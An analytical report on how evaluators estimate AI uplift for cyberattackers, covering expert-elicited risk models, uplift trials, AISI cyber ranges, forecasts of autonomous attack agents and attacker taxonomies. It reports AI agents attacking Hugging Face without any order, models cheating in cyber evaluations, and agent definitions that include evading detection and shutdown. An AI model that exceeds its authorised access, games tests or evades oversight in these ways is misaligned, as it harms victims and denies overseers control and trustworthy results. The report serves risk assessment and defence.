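The $1 million budget hardly matters. The researchers conclude that money does not limit the number of attempts, because tools are cheap and the ransomware supplier takes a share of the proceeds instead of a large fee. Many of their reasons for the success probabilities concern the victim, so the same gang could have a very different chance of success against other victims. For example, they cite a survey in which only 34% of medium-sized companies used multi-factor login, compared with 87% of large ones.

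Publishing all these numbers also lets readers check whether they are consistent. At 200 attempts and a 1.9% chance of payment, each gang collects about four ransoms a year, but the researchers suggest elsewhere that a gang might need about 12 to support itself and stay motivated. Even the upper estimate of 500 attempts would produce fewer than ten ransoms.

Part of the mismatch arises because the researchers assume about a 10% chance of technical success when estimating the number of attempts, but their step-by-step figures multiply to about 6%. Using 10% would raise the number of ransoms to six, still half of 12. Perhaps some steps are easier than the experts think, or gangs survive on less. A qualitative description such as "a capable ransomware group" would not have exposed the mismatch.

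### From benchmark scores to uplift

Next, to estimate how AI would change each factor, the researchers considered two dozen tests of AI models' cyber abilities and chose two. Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag challenges and measures the difficulty of each by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench uses real software flaws that earned rewards for the people who found them.

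The risk models link each factor to one benchmark. Experts considered a series of increasingly difficult tasks. For each task, they estimated what the factor would become if an AI model could solve it and all the easier ones. For example, how often would criminals succeed in breaking into a company if they had an AI model that could find a particular flaw in a web server?

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave a best guess, the highest and lowest plausible values, and a level of confidence in that range. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and estimated again. Even with only five tasks per benchmark, each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates for the ransomware scenario. The researchers saved some work by not asking about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time.

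The nine experts worked on only that one scenario. For the other eight, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, including a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence. One human expert then checked all the simulated estimates for implausible values. Most of the comparison between attacker levels therefore depends on Claude's estimates of how much AI models help attackers.

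The researchers also had to convert current AI models' scores into a position on each list of tasks, although models do not always solve tasks in order of difficulty. On BountyBench, the best system in their data had solved five of the 47 tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st, counting from the easiest. These ranks add up to 113. The longest run of ranks starting at 1 that adds up to no more than 113 ends at 14, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. This is a workable compromise, but it credits the system with easy tasks it failed and ignores the hardest ones it solved.

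For the human experts' estimates, the researchers used a task that they describe as ranked 13th but list elsewhere as 16th. If 16th is right, the task breaks their own rule, and their estimate of what the best AI of 2025 added may be somewhat too high.

### What the estimates showed

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher when attackers had the best AI of autumn 2025. The biggest proportional increase was in the OC1 phishing scenario. The simulated experts said this was because AI models could already write personalised emails and collect information about the recipients. That doesn't show that amateurs gain most from AI in general, because language models are particularly good at writing convincing text.

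The results showed no consistent pattern by attacker level. Expected damage fell in the OC5 espionage scenario and in the OC3 attack on a large company. One possible reason, given by the simulated experts, is that AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But the experts also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline did. Cutting off a baseline range's long upper tail lowers the average even when the most likely value stays the same. The researchers think this contributed to the apparent falls, so these falls are weak evidence that AI makes elite attackers less effective.

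None of the four factors explained most of the uplift across the scenarios. Some experts in the ransomware workshop thought AI would bring in new gangs by providing better technical help. Others replied that joining the business was harder than learning the techniques, since LockBit, a large ransomware group, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims take a threat more seriously from a group with a reputation.

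This disagreement matters because an OC level combines skill with people, money and infrastructure. An AI model may give an individual a syndicate's technical knowledge but not its reputation or business contacts. The experts also noticed differences within OC3. Some thought AI could help the weaker gangs a good deal but the stronger ones only a little. In that case, the average for the level would rise but would describe neither group well.

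The human experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of gangs or the size of a ransom, than for probabilities. Their estimates of quantities also varied more as the benchmark tasks became harder. One reason may be that a probability can't exceed 100%, while a number of attacks has no such limit.

The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The formula multiplies these estimates, so if both the number of gangs and the number of attempts are 70% too low, the number of attacks is 91% too low. For the whole ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase in damage could be more than ten times larger than the simulated experts'. The same bias may affect the eight scenarios that only the simulated experts assessed.

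The number of attempts per actor is a good place to look for it. This number was never the largest contributor to the estimated changes, partly because the simulated experts expected criminals to worry about detection and run short of infrastructure. But *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent in an extortion campaign against 17 organisations in one month.

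In SaferAI's model, a ten-person OC3 gang makes 200 attempts a year without AI, or about 17 a month. One person with an AI agent therefore matched that gang's monthly rate. This is only one case, and he stole data without also having to encrypt files. Still, it suggests that AI may affect the number of attacks more than the simulated experts estimated, and a test that measures only success against one target would not detect this effect.

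### Moving up to better-defended targets

The two ransomware scenarios have the same attacker and method but different targets, and so do the two electricity scenarios. These pairs are the closest the study comes to a controlled comparison. The researchers included them to find out whether AI helps attackers move from small targets to larger, better-defended ones, an effect they call target uplift.

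The ransomware results showed no clear sign of it. With better AI, more gangs attacked small companies, and successful attacks on them rose sharply. The number of gangs attacking large companies hardly changed, and successful attacks on them rose modestly. The electricity results were mixed. The number of attackers rose more for the large company than for the regional one, especially at the highest AI capability, but the number of successful attacks rose less.

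These pairs matter to an evaluator because they keep the attacker's level fixed. A gang that starts breaking into large companies is more dangerous even if it still has ten members and $1 million, but a report that gave only its OC level would show no change.

However, the targets differ in more than their defences. The larger ransomware victim has many more employees and much higher revenue, and the gang hopes to get $1 million from it, compared with $100,000 from the smaller one. If more gangs attacked large companies, AI could have helped them get past better security or manage a larger and more profitable attack. Separating these explanations would require comparing two companies of similar size and wealth with different levels of protection.

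The formula also works poorly for attacks that nobody currently attempts. The researchers give the example of an amateur attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. The baseline number of attackers is zero, so the estimated risk stays zero whatever the multiplier. Someone would have to estimate from scratch how many amateurs would try it with AI. An assessment of whether AI lets attackers do things far above their usual level therefore can't rely only on multiplying past crime rates.

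### What the benchmarks can still tell

The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, though they think the models can help with comparisons and priorities. Comparisons between attacker levels need particular caution because the targets and methods also change between levels.

They also assume that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI model and that defenders do not respond. Both assumptions can make the estimated damage too high. But experts find it hard to account for rare disasters when they estimate an average, which could make the estimated damage too low.

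Real attacks can involve attackers at more than one level. In one OC2 scenario, a small criminal operation steals logins and sells them, perhaps to an OC3 ransomware gang. Most of the harm happens after the sale, and the researchers had to estimate it roughly. They suggest linking the OC2 and OC3 models in future. If AI helps the seller find better logins and so makes the gang's attacks easier, an evaluator who tests each attacker separately could miss that effect.

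The benchmark scores are also old, since the researchers' "state of the art" dates from about October 2025. For Cybench, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 55%, up from 12.5% for GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024. After another year of progress, their "saturated" estimates are probably a better guide to Cybench than their "state of the art" ones. The BountyBench score was low even then, because it came from the paper that introduced the benchmark and the public leaderboard had no results for newer models. The researchers warned that this probably made them underestimate uplift.

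The mapping can't distinguish between AI models that can all solve its hardest task. If one model could only just solve every task and its successor could also plan a whole intrusion, the estimated risk would be the same for both. The Cybench scale ends especially early, because its hardest task in the mapping ranks 38th out of 42.

The researchers chose these benchmarks partly because AI models had not yet saturated them. Replacing them would mean choosing harder tasks and asking experts for new estimates, which takes weeks or months. Jackson and colleagues recommend a similar probability model that combines benchmark scores with other evidence, such as expert attempts to misuse the AI model, and takes in new information as it appears. The estimates could then keep changing after AI models saturate a benchmark. For now, the saturated end of SaferAI's mapping matters most for new AI models,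 and the human experts were least certain about the total damage there.

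## Placing a tested AI system on the scale

An evaluator who has tested an AI model might sum up the result as an operational capacity level, perhaps by reporting that the model "reaches OC3". That could mean that the model raises a person from a lower level to OC3, or that the model working alone matches an OC3 team. A test of one claim can be poor evidence for the other.

Both claims need a fixed comparison. AI changes how much an amateur can do, but he still works alone with at most $1,000, so by his resources he stays at OC1. "Raised to OC2" therefore has to mean that he now does about as well as a lone professional with several weeks and $10,000. That professional has to work without AI, or with the AI available on a stated date, because if the professional also kept getting better models, the amateur could improve enormously and never catch up.

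### A trial of AI help for less skilled attackers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned RAND to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the resulting randomised trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Its 157 participants attempted challenges in network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half of them could use AI models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

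RAND tested whether novices and "technical" participants could complete three attack chains from end to end, with and without AI. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher for novices and 5 points higher for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimates of AI's effect were generally not statistically significant, so AI may have made little or no difference to how many people finished.

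A rough calculation shows how uncertain such results can be. If the 157 people had split evenly by skill and by access to AI, each of the four groups would have had about 39. Suppose 20% of the novices finished without AI and 38% with it. The 95% confidence interval for that 18-point uplift would be about −2 to 38 points. The difference in uplift between novices and technical participants is even harder to estimate. If 50% of the technical participants finished without AI and 55% with it, the difference would be 13 points, with a margin of error of nearly 30 points either way. RAND accordingly describes the evidence that novices gain more as limited.

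The novices' uplift was strongest on the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, without helping equally at every step. On the scale, people who can start an attack only with AI's help enter OC1 from below, which increases the number of amateur attackers without moving any of them up to OC2.

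Among participants who finished a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. These differences were not significant either. The speeds also come from different people, and some of the novices who finished with AI might never have finished without it.

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least one request, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-up requests. The trial therefore measured how much the models helped while the developers' safeguards were in place, and the same models might help a weight thief more without those safeguards.

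Even a large and certain uplift would not have shown that AI moves people from OC1 to OC2. Participants had eight hours, less than the several days OC1 allows, and no group of professionals worked on the same chains for several weeks. To test the claim directly, RAND would have needed to compare amateurs with AI, amateurs without it, and OC2 professionals without it, giving each group the time its level allows.

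### When the agent does the work

The trial's models were already ageing when RAND published the results in May 2026. A month later, RAND published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, in which Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Claude Code is an Anthropic tool that lets a model run commands and write programs itself. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20.

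The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge. They intervened only a little, to deal with processes that had stopped responding. From this they conclude that anyone who could install Claude Code could now carry out attacks that were beyond novices and fairly technical users in 2025.

The follow-up was not another randomised trial. It replaced the 2025 models with newer ones and chatbots with agents at the same time, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. The researchers who typed the prompts also knew the challenges, even if they kept that knowledge out of the prompts. In one case, an agent used progress that a different model had already made on the same system, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a finding about real attacks, since an intruder might build on a previous intruder's work, but it also means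 that not every solution started from a clean system.

Still, these points can't fully explain a change from almost no completions to completing everything. That change also affects what an uplift test measures. In the trial, a person had to understand the chatbot's advice and act on it, so their own skill mattered. When an agent carries out the attack, a novice and an expert may get similar results from the same short prompt, and "a person using the model" becomes hard to distinguish from "the model alone".

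But this does not place the agents at OC2. An OC1 amateur might have solved some of the harder challenges in several days, even though the 2025 participants failed to do so in eight hours. The challenges also had no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues argue that evaluations now need defenders who can detect and counter an attack, because undefended systems have become too easy for models. They add that tests of offence alone don't measure how AI helps defenders.

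Active defenders would make a test more realistic but also more expensive to build, and its result would be harder to place on the scale because it would depend on how good the defenders are. If one agent gets past two junior analysts and another fails against a veteran team, the difference may reflect the defenders' skill more than the agents'.

### A worked example: "The Last Ones"

AISI's cyber ranges test models working alone. The best known is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

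Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to finish, succeeding in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

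By mid-May the figures had risen to six in ten for Mythos Preview and three in ten for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Mythos Preview had also finished Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, three times in ten. In July, The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5.

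Ten attempts give only a rough idea of a success rate. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten are consistent with a rate from about 26% to 88%.

To assign an OC level to a completed run, an evaluator needs to know more than that the system completed it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives most of the other details needed, including the cost of a long run.

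| Dimension | The Last Ones | Compared with RAND's levels |
|---|---|---|
| People | One human expert, or one run of a model | Fits OC1 |
| Skill | An expert's | Above OC1 |
| Time | About 20 human hours | Fits OC1 |
| Money | About $85 for a full-length run of Claude Opus 4.6 | Fits OC1 |
| Infrastructure | AISI supplies it | Not tested |
| Access | AISI gives the model a way into the network | Not tested |

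Twenty hours is two and a half working days, well within OC1's "several days". But someone who can take over a network of about 20 machines in that time has much more than OC1's limited expertise. In AISI's skill tiers, "expert" tasks are those that typically need at least ten years of cybersecurity experience, which a member of an OC3 team could have.

An OC2 rating would overstate the model's ability in some respects and understate it in others. An OC2 professional has to break into the network using his own servers and software, whereas the model starts inside. He also has to avoid setting off an alarm, while the range has no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would trigger one. However, some OC2 professionals may not have the skill to finish the range. The range cannot support a rating above OC3, because it leaves out the spies and physical access that teams at those levels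 have.

The level would also depend on how much computing the evaluator allowed. AISI set a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still making progress near that limit. With a limit of ten million, the same model would have looked weaker. In another post, AISI found that raising such limits changes both the measured ability of models and how fast the best ones seem to improve. AISI also found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations. A model that reaches the goal through a shortcut that exists only in the test is less capable elsewhere than its completed run suggests.

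### A harder range with no planted route

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no deliberate path for the attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it.

In December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that an unrelated fault did not interrupt. GPT-5.6 Sol, the leader on The Last Ones in July, failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs are still consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but the contrast with the older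 model is clear.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI gave the models only an objective. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This is evidence of skill well beyond OC1, and probably beyond that of many OC2 professionals.

Zero Energy is a better test of skill than The Last Ones, but it leaves many of the same dimensions untested. It had automated protection on its machines but no security team. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' defences. A fault in the network also gave the models more access than AISI intended, so they started from what AISI calls "assumed compromise", though without a login. The range was small, with no real users and no cloud services.

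Some other limits may instead have led the test to understate the models' abilities. Better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide might have improved the results, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI calling them "a floor, not a ceiling". AISI did not measure uplift, meaning how much the models could help a human attacker, so the results are mainly evidence of what the models can do alone.

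Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided. But he also said the test provided no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

Other tests give some idea of how well models evade detection. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. The gains were larger on simulated network attacks, from 94% to 100%, and on finding and exploiting flaws, from 85% to 100%.

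These same two models got opposite results on Zero Energy, but probably not because one was better at staying hidden. Both might have failed if a security team had been watching. So even "skill", a single row in RAND's definitions, covers abilities that can improve at very different rates.

Irregular also found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on "fully hardened" targets, while AISI calls Zero Energy a hardened network. These results need not conflict, because "hardened" has no agreed meaning. *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) tested earlier models on a set of open ranges. It reports that agents completed a fair share of realistic attack tasks, but set off decoys, left warning signs when a defence was active, and gave inconsistent results between runs.

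### Copies for people, computing for wages

RAND uses headcount, time and money as rough measures of what an operation can do. These measures work if one skilled person does about one person's work and costs about one person's wages, but AI weakens both assumptions.

The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $11 an hour. OC1's $1,000 budget would pay for five such runs, and OC3's $1 million for nearly 6,000. Running ten copies day and night for four months would cost about $320,000, roughly a third of OC3's budget. The copies would run for more than four times as many hours as ten people would work in 40-hour weeks.

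An hour of a model's time is not equivalent to an hour of a person's. Extra copies of a model also add less than extra staff in some ways, because the copies tend to share the same gaps, while a team of a hundred people would include someone who thinks differently or knows an obscure system from a previous job. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy on every attempt, so a hundred copies making the same kind of attempt probably would not have got in.

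Running more copies of a model doesn't always save time either. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Ten copies working separately would be more likely than one copy to produce a fast run, but they would not finish in half an hour, because many steps of an attack depend on the previous step.

Copies of an AI system help most when an attack consists of many separate attempts. An attacker can try a thousand possible entrances at once and needs only one to work. An attacker can also repeat an unreliable attack cheaply. If a model succeeded in 30% of attempts at $85 each, $1,000 would buy 11 attempts, with about a 98% chance that at least one would succeed, provided the attempts were independent and nobody noticed the failures. Against a defended company, the first failure might raise the alarm and make the other ten attempts less likely to succeed.

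Model prices also change much faster than wages. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, on tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28, about 45 times less. The gap was smaller between Claude Opus 4.6, at $15.17, and GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, at $6.12.

A falling price can make the same attack look less serious on RAND's scale. If an attack's computing cost falls from $12,500 to $280 in a year, its budget drops from OC3's range to OC1's, but it does the victim just as much harm. The cheaper attack is more worrying because more people can afford it. RAND's budget ceilings can stay as they are, but what attackers can buy within each one has changed since 2024, so the feasibility scores need updating first.

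Attackers who use an AI model may still need untraceable servers, money for bribes, and a way to collect a ransom. A rented model is also less dependable than their own staff because they can lose access to it, a risk they can avoid by using a model with public or stolen weights.

### Seven hundred agents for a few days

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had ordered the attack. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, investigated and found that about 700 agents took part over six days, and that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI confirmed METR's figure. Fortune (2026) gives slightly different dates, July 9 to 13.

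The agents gained full control of at least one of Hugging Face's production machines and ran their own code on 41 servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also accessed some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. This was a real company's network, so the case avoids one weakness of cyber ranges.

RAND describes attackers by headcount and time, as in "ten people for several months", and the two could place this operation at different levels. If each agent counts as a person, 700 agents are far above OC4's ceiling of 100 people, so the operation belongs at OC5. By duration, five or six days might still fit OC1's "several days".

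The amount of work gives another answer. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. If a person needed five minutes for each action, the work would take about 1,470 hours, or nearly four weeks for ten people, which suggests OC3. But if all 700 agents had worked continuously for five days, they would have put in 84,000 hours, about 12 times what ten people could do in four months. The first calculation is probably closer, since 17,600 actions come to only 25 per agent.

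These numbers don't measure how hard the work was. A careful human team might have reached the same machines in a few hundred actions, because it would have dropped unpromising routes sooner. The agents could tolerate many failed attempts. Fortune quotes Hugging Face as saying that agents greatly increase how many paths an attacker can test and how quickly the attacker can replace those that fail.

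CyberScoop reports that the agents were copies of two models, mainly of one internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. They therefore didn't have 700 different sets of skills, whereas OC5's thousand people come from several professions.

Besides doing the labour, a group that attacks a company for "several months" may have to keep its access through software updates, password changes and staff noticing something odd. A few days of intense activity don't test that ability. However, a faster attack gives defenders less time to respond, and RAND's scale, which treats a longer working time as a sign of greater capacity, has no way to count that speed in the attacker's favour.

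An evaluator could avoid counting agents by asking experts what an unaided human team would have needed to gain the same access to the same company. The answer might be "three experienced people for six weeks", which would fit OC3. This estimate would apply only to that company, and experts could easily disagree on it, but it would at least compare what the AI system achieved with what a human team could achieve.

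The answer would still leave out infrastructure and access. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, while a criminal group would need computers of its own. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, where they were already running. They resembled insiders at OpenAI but were outsiders at Hugging Face, so the same agents had different levels of access to the two companies in the same week.

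### Could an agent match a crime syndicate?

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, describes AI systems that could run multi-stage cyber campaigns by themselves about as well as today's top criminal groups or state-affiliated attackers.

To meet the definition, a system must be able to run operations equivalent to those of a crime syndicate at OC3 on RAND's scale. The definition does not include insiders. The threshold was set at OC3 in the belief that operations at this level become sustained campaigns that matter to national security.

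OC3 is therefore part of their definition, but they did not claim that any existing system met it. They wrote that models could not yet automate a sophisticated operation from end to end, though they thought systems that could might be possible by the end of the decade.

Their definition also requires more than RAND's does. The system has to set up its own infrastructure, coordinate its copies, obtain computing power and money, avoid detection and shutdown, and adapt as defenders respond. A human gang does most of these things too, but nobody lists them as skills. The Last Ones and Zero Energy supply the infrastructure and computing power, so success on either is evidence for only part of the definition.

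One piece of real-world evidence is a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a group probably sponsored by the Chinese state. AI agents carried out 80–90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets, but people still ran the campaign, and the 10–20% they did themselves may have included the hardest decisions.

The forecast rests on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that it completes half the time. The researchers set a target of one month, or about 192 working hours:

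| | Software engineering | Cyber tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 6 hours 34 minutes (December 2025) | 1 hour 20 minutes (mid-2025) |
| Doublings needed to reach 192 hours | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Assumed doubling time | 7 months | 8 months |
| Estimated arrival | Late 2028 | Spring 2030 |

They call this a suggestive sketch, with good reason. An attack may need much better than even odds of success at a step where one mistake would expose it, and at 80% reliability the software engineering horizon in the table falls from over six hours to 55 minutes. The tasks also don't test abilities such as staying hidden for months.

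Help Net Security reports that by May 2026 AISI had shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks from eight months to 4.7, and that two newer models had then beaten that trend. With a doubling time of 4.7 months and everything else unchanged, the projected date for cyber tasks moves from spring 2030 to about spring 2028.

The choice of a one-month target matters just as much. Ten people working for four months put in 40 person-months, and a target 40 times as long needs another 5.3 doublings. With the original doubling times, the dates would move to late 2031 for software engineering and late 2033 for cyber tasks. A one-month target makes sense if copies of the AI system can replace the other nine people and if no single piece of the work takes longer than a month. The Hugging Face attack suggests that copies can divide up a large search for a way in, but it lasted only a few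 days in July, too short to show whether they can also divide up a quiet operation that lasts for months.

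## Other ways of describing the attacker in an assessment

RAND's scale describes an attacker by resources that AI agents can partly replace. Other schemes grade the task, the attack step, or each of the attacker's attributes separately. The schemes are easier to compare when applied to the same hypothetical case.

A ransomware group of ten people plans to spend six weeks and $200,000 attacking a mid-sized hospital. They are experienced, they rent their servers, and they know nobody at the hospital. They also have an AI agent that can run commands by itself. The hospital has two security staff and some medical equipment that runs on old software.

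On RAND's scale this is an OC3 operation by an outside group, because its headcount and budget both exceed OC2's limits. An evaluator could recruit teams of ten experienced professionals, give half of the teams the agent, and see which teams can shut down a simulated hospital. But the group would have the same OC level without the agent, and knowing the level doesn't help the evaluator decide which parts of the attack to examine.

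### Grading the task instead of the attacker

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its capture-the-flag challenges by how much expertise a person would need to solve them. In April 2026, it used four tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* associates apprentice tasks with less than a year of experience and expert tasks with more than ten years.

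AISI's earlier definitions were slightly different. A technical non-expert was someone like a software developer with little knowledge of security, an apprentice had one to three years in the field, and a practitioner had three to ten. "Apprentice-level" results from different years may therefore use different definitions.

The tier belongs to the task, and a tested model gets a success rate for each tier. The Decoder reported these approximate scores for Claude Mythos Preview:

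| Tier | Success rate | Limit per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | 95% | 2.5 million tokens |
| Apprentice | 85% | 2.5 million tokens |
| Practitioner | 93% | 50 million tokens |
| Expert | 73% | 50 million tokens |

The model did better on practitioner tasks than on the supposedly easier apprentice tasks, presumably because it had 20 times as many tokens.

Small differences between models' scores don't mean much. In a later comparison, Digital Watch reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. That gap is smaller than the one between Mythos Preview's two results.

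The main advantage of this scheme is that evaluators can measure models against it. AISI can run the same challenges on each new model, and the results show progress clearly. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of apprentice tasks, and no model could complete an expert task before April 2025.

But even the expert challenges test skills separately, as AISI points out, while a real attack may involve dozens of connected steps. The tiers also leave out money, colleagues and infrastructure. Ten apprentices with an established extortion business could do more harm than one expert with no way to collect a ransom.

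For the hospital attack, an evaluator would look at the hardest technical steps. If the group relies on known flaws and standard tools, those steps might be at practitioner level. The evaluator would then test the agent on practitioner challenges and perhaps some expert ones. A high score would suggest that the agent could do much of the technical work, but not that it could choose a ransom the hospital would pay.

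These tiers could make RAND's description of skill more precise. OC1's "limited professional expertise" sounds like an apprentice's, and OC2's broadly capable individual sounds like a practitioner. An OC3 group might include both practitioners and experts. The match is only approximate, and it stops being useful at OC4 and OC5, where technical skill is just part of the attacker's advantage.

### Six attributes instead of one level

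*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, by James Zhang, proposes grading each of an attacker's attributes separately, whereas RAND combines them into one level. Zhang wrote it as his final project for a master's degree at Tsinghua University. It draws on a wide range of earlier research but is not an established standard.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Number of tiers |
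|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Writes prompts in an existing AI interface | Makes breakthroughs in what AI systems can do | 5 |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows nothing relevant about the kind of attack | Has intuitive mastery and can innovate | 5 |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a very small cluster | An institution that keeps its knowledge when people leave | 5 |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities | 4 |
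| Financial capacity | Less than $1,000 | More than $10 million | 5 |
| Time horizon | Less than 24 hours | More than six months | 5 |

"Technical sophistication" here means skill with AI, while hacking skill counts as domain knowledge. RAND's definitions don't separate the two. The distinction matters for the hospital group because excellent hackers who only ask a chatbot questions may get less from AI than mediocre hackers who can build a good agent.

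The six attributes allow 12,500 different profiles, compared with RAND's five levels, so some awkward cases are easier to describe. An assessment can describe an insider as one person with privileged access and very little money, without putting them in the same category as a crime syndicate. It can describe the property developer who spent $300,000 on a zero-day as having a large budget, no organisation and less than a week of time.

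The two schemes' dollar boundaries mostly match. Both have boundaries at $1,000, $1 million and $10 million, but OC2's ceiling of $10,000 falls inside Zhang's tier of $1,000 to $50,000. Zhang based his boundaries on what attackers had spent, using sources including a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe.

Zhang's evidence on time is weaker. For cyberattacks, he used the time intruders had spent inside a network before detection, which had a median of 14 days in 2025. That leaves out preparation, which might take a gang a month for an attack that lasts one night. He acknowledges this and treats the figures as a proxy.

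More detail also gives evaluators more to disagree about. One of Zhang's examples is a criminal group of five with "intermediate technical fluency" in AI and rented infrastructure. He puts its AI skill in the "advanced" tier, one above "intermediate", and its infrastructure in the "dedicated" tier, which he defines as infrastructure that attackers own and control. A second evaluator could reasonably grade both lower.

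The hospital group raises a similar problem. Zhang's "group" tier covers about four to 12 people under informal leadership, while his "specialized" tier covers 12 to 30 people with defined roles. Ten people with defined roles fit the "group" tier by headcount but the "specialized" tier by structure.

Even so, the profile is useful for designing a trial. Zhang recommends writing it down before the test, as medical researchers do when they publish their analysis plans in advance, so that evaluators can't choose a convenient attacker after seeing the results. The profile also affects how hard evaluators should work to bring out a model's abilities. They might try only clever prompts when the attacker is a basic user, but retrain the model when the attacker is an expert.

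Evaluators can also give the model hints about anything the attacker would already know. Otherwise, the model might fail at a step where the attacker wouldn't need help. For the hospital, this means a trial with skilled hackers who can build AI tools, given six weeks and a $200,000 budget that includes computing.

The profile doesn't include a description of the victim or the number of similar groups, but it could still work well alongside an OC level. An evaluator might report "OC3, outside group" for readers who know RAND's scale, then list the profile's six attributes for anyone who wants to repeat the test.

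### Looking for the expensive step

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) starts with the attack instead of the attacker. Some attacks are rare because one of their steps takes a lot of time, money or skill. The paper argues that the main danger is AI sharply reducing those requirements, which would let many more people carry out the whole attack.

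Suppose an attack takes 100 hours, including 60 to find a usable flaw and five to write a phishing email. If AI makes the search for a flaw ten times faster, the attack takes 46 hours. Writing the email ten times faster would reduce the total only to 95.5 hours, so a test of phishing emails could show a large gain that hardly changes the attack.

The framework has four stages:

1. Choose a set of representative attacks, such as phishing, ransomware and flooding a service with traffic.
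2. Find the bottlenecks, meaning the steps that are especially hard or costly for attackers.
3. Design tests of how much AI reduces the cost of those steps.
4. Run the tests and combine the results into a score for the model's effect on attack costs.

For the first stage, the researchers examined over 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They compared their set of attacks to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. To find bottlenecks, they used records of past breaches and asked experts to estimate the relative costs of different steps.

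The tests can measure how long a step takes, how often it succeeds, how much expertise it still requires, and whether AI can repeat it against many targets.

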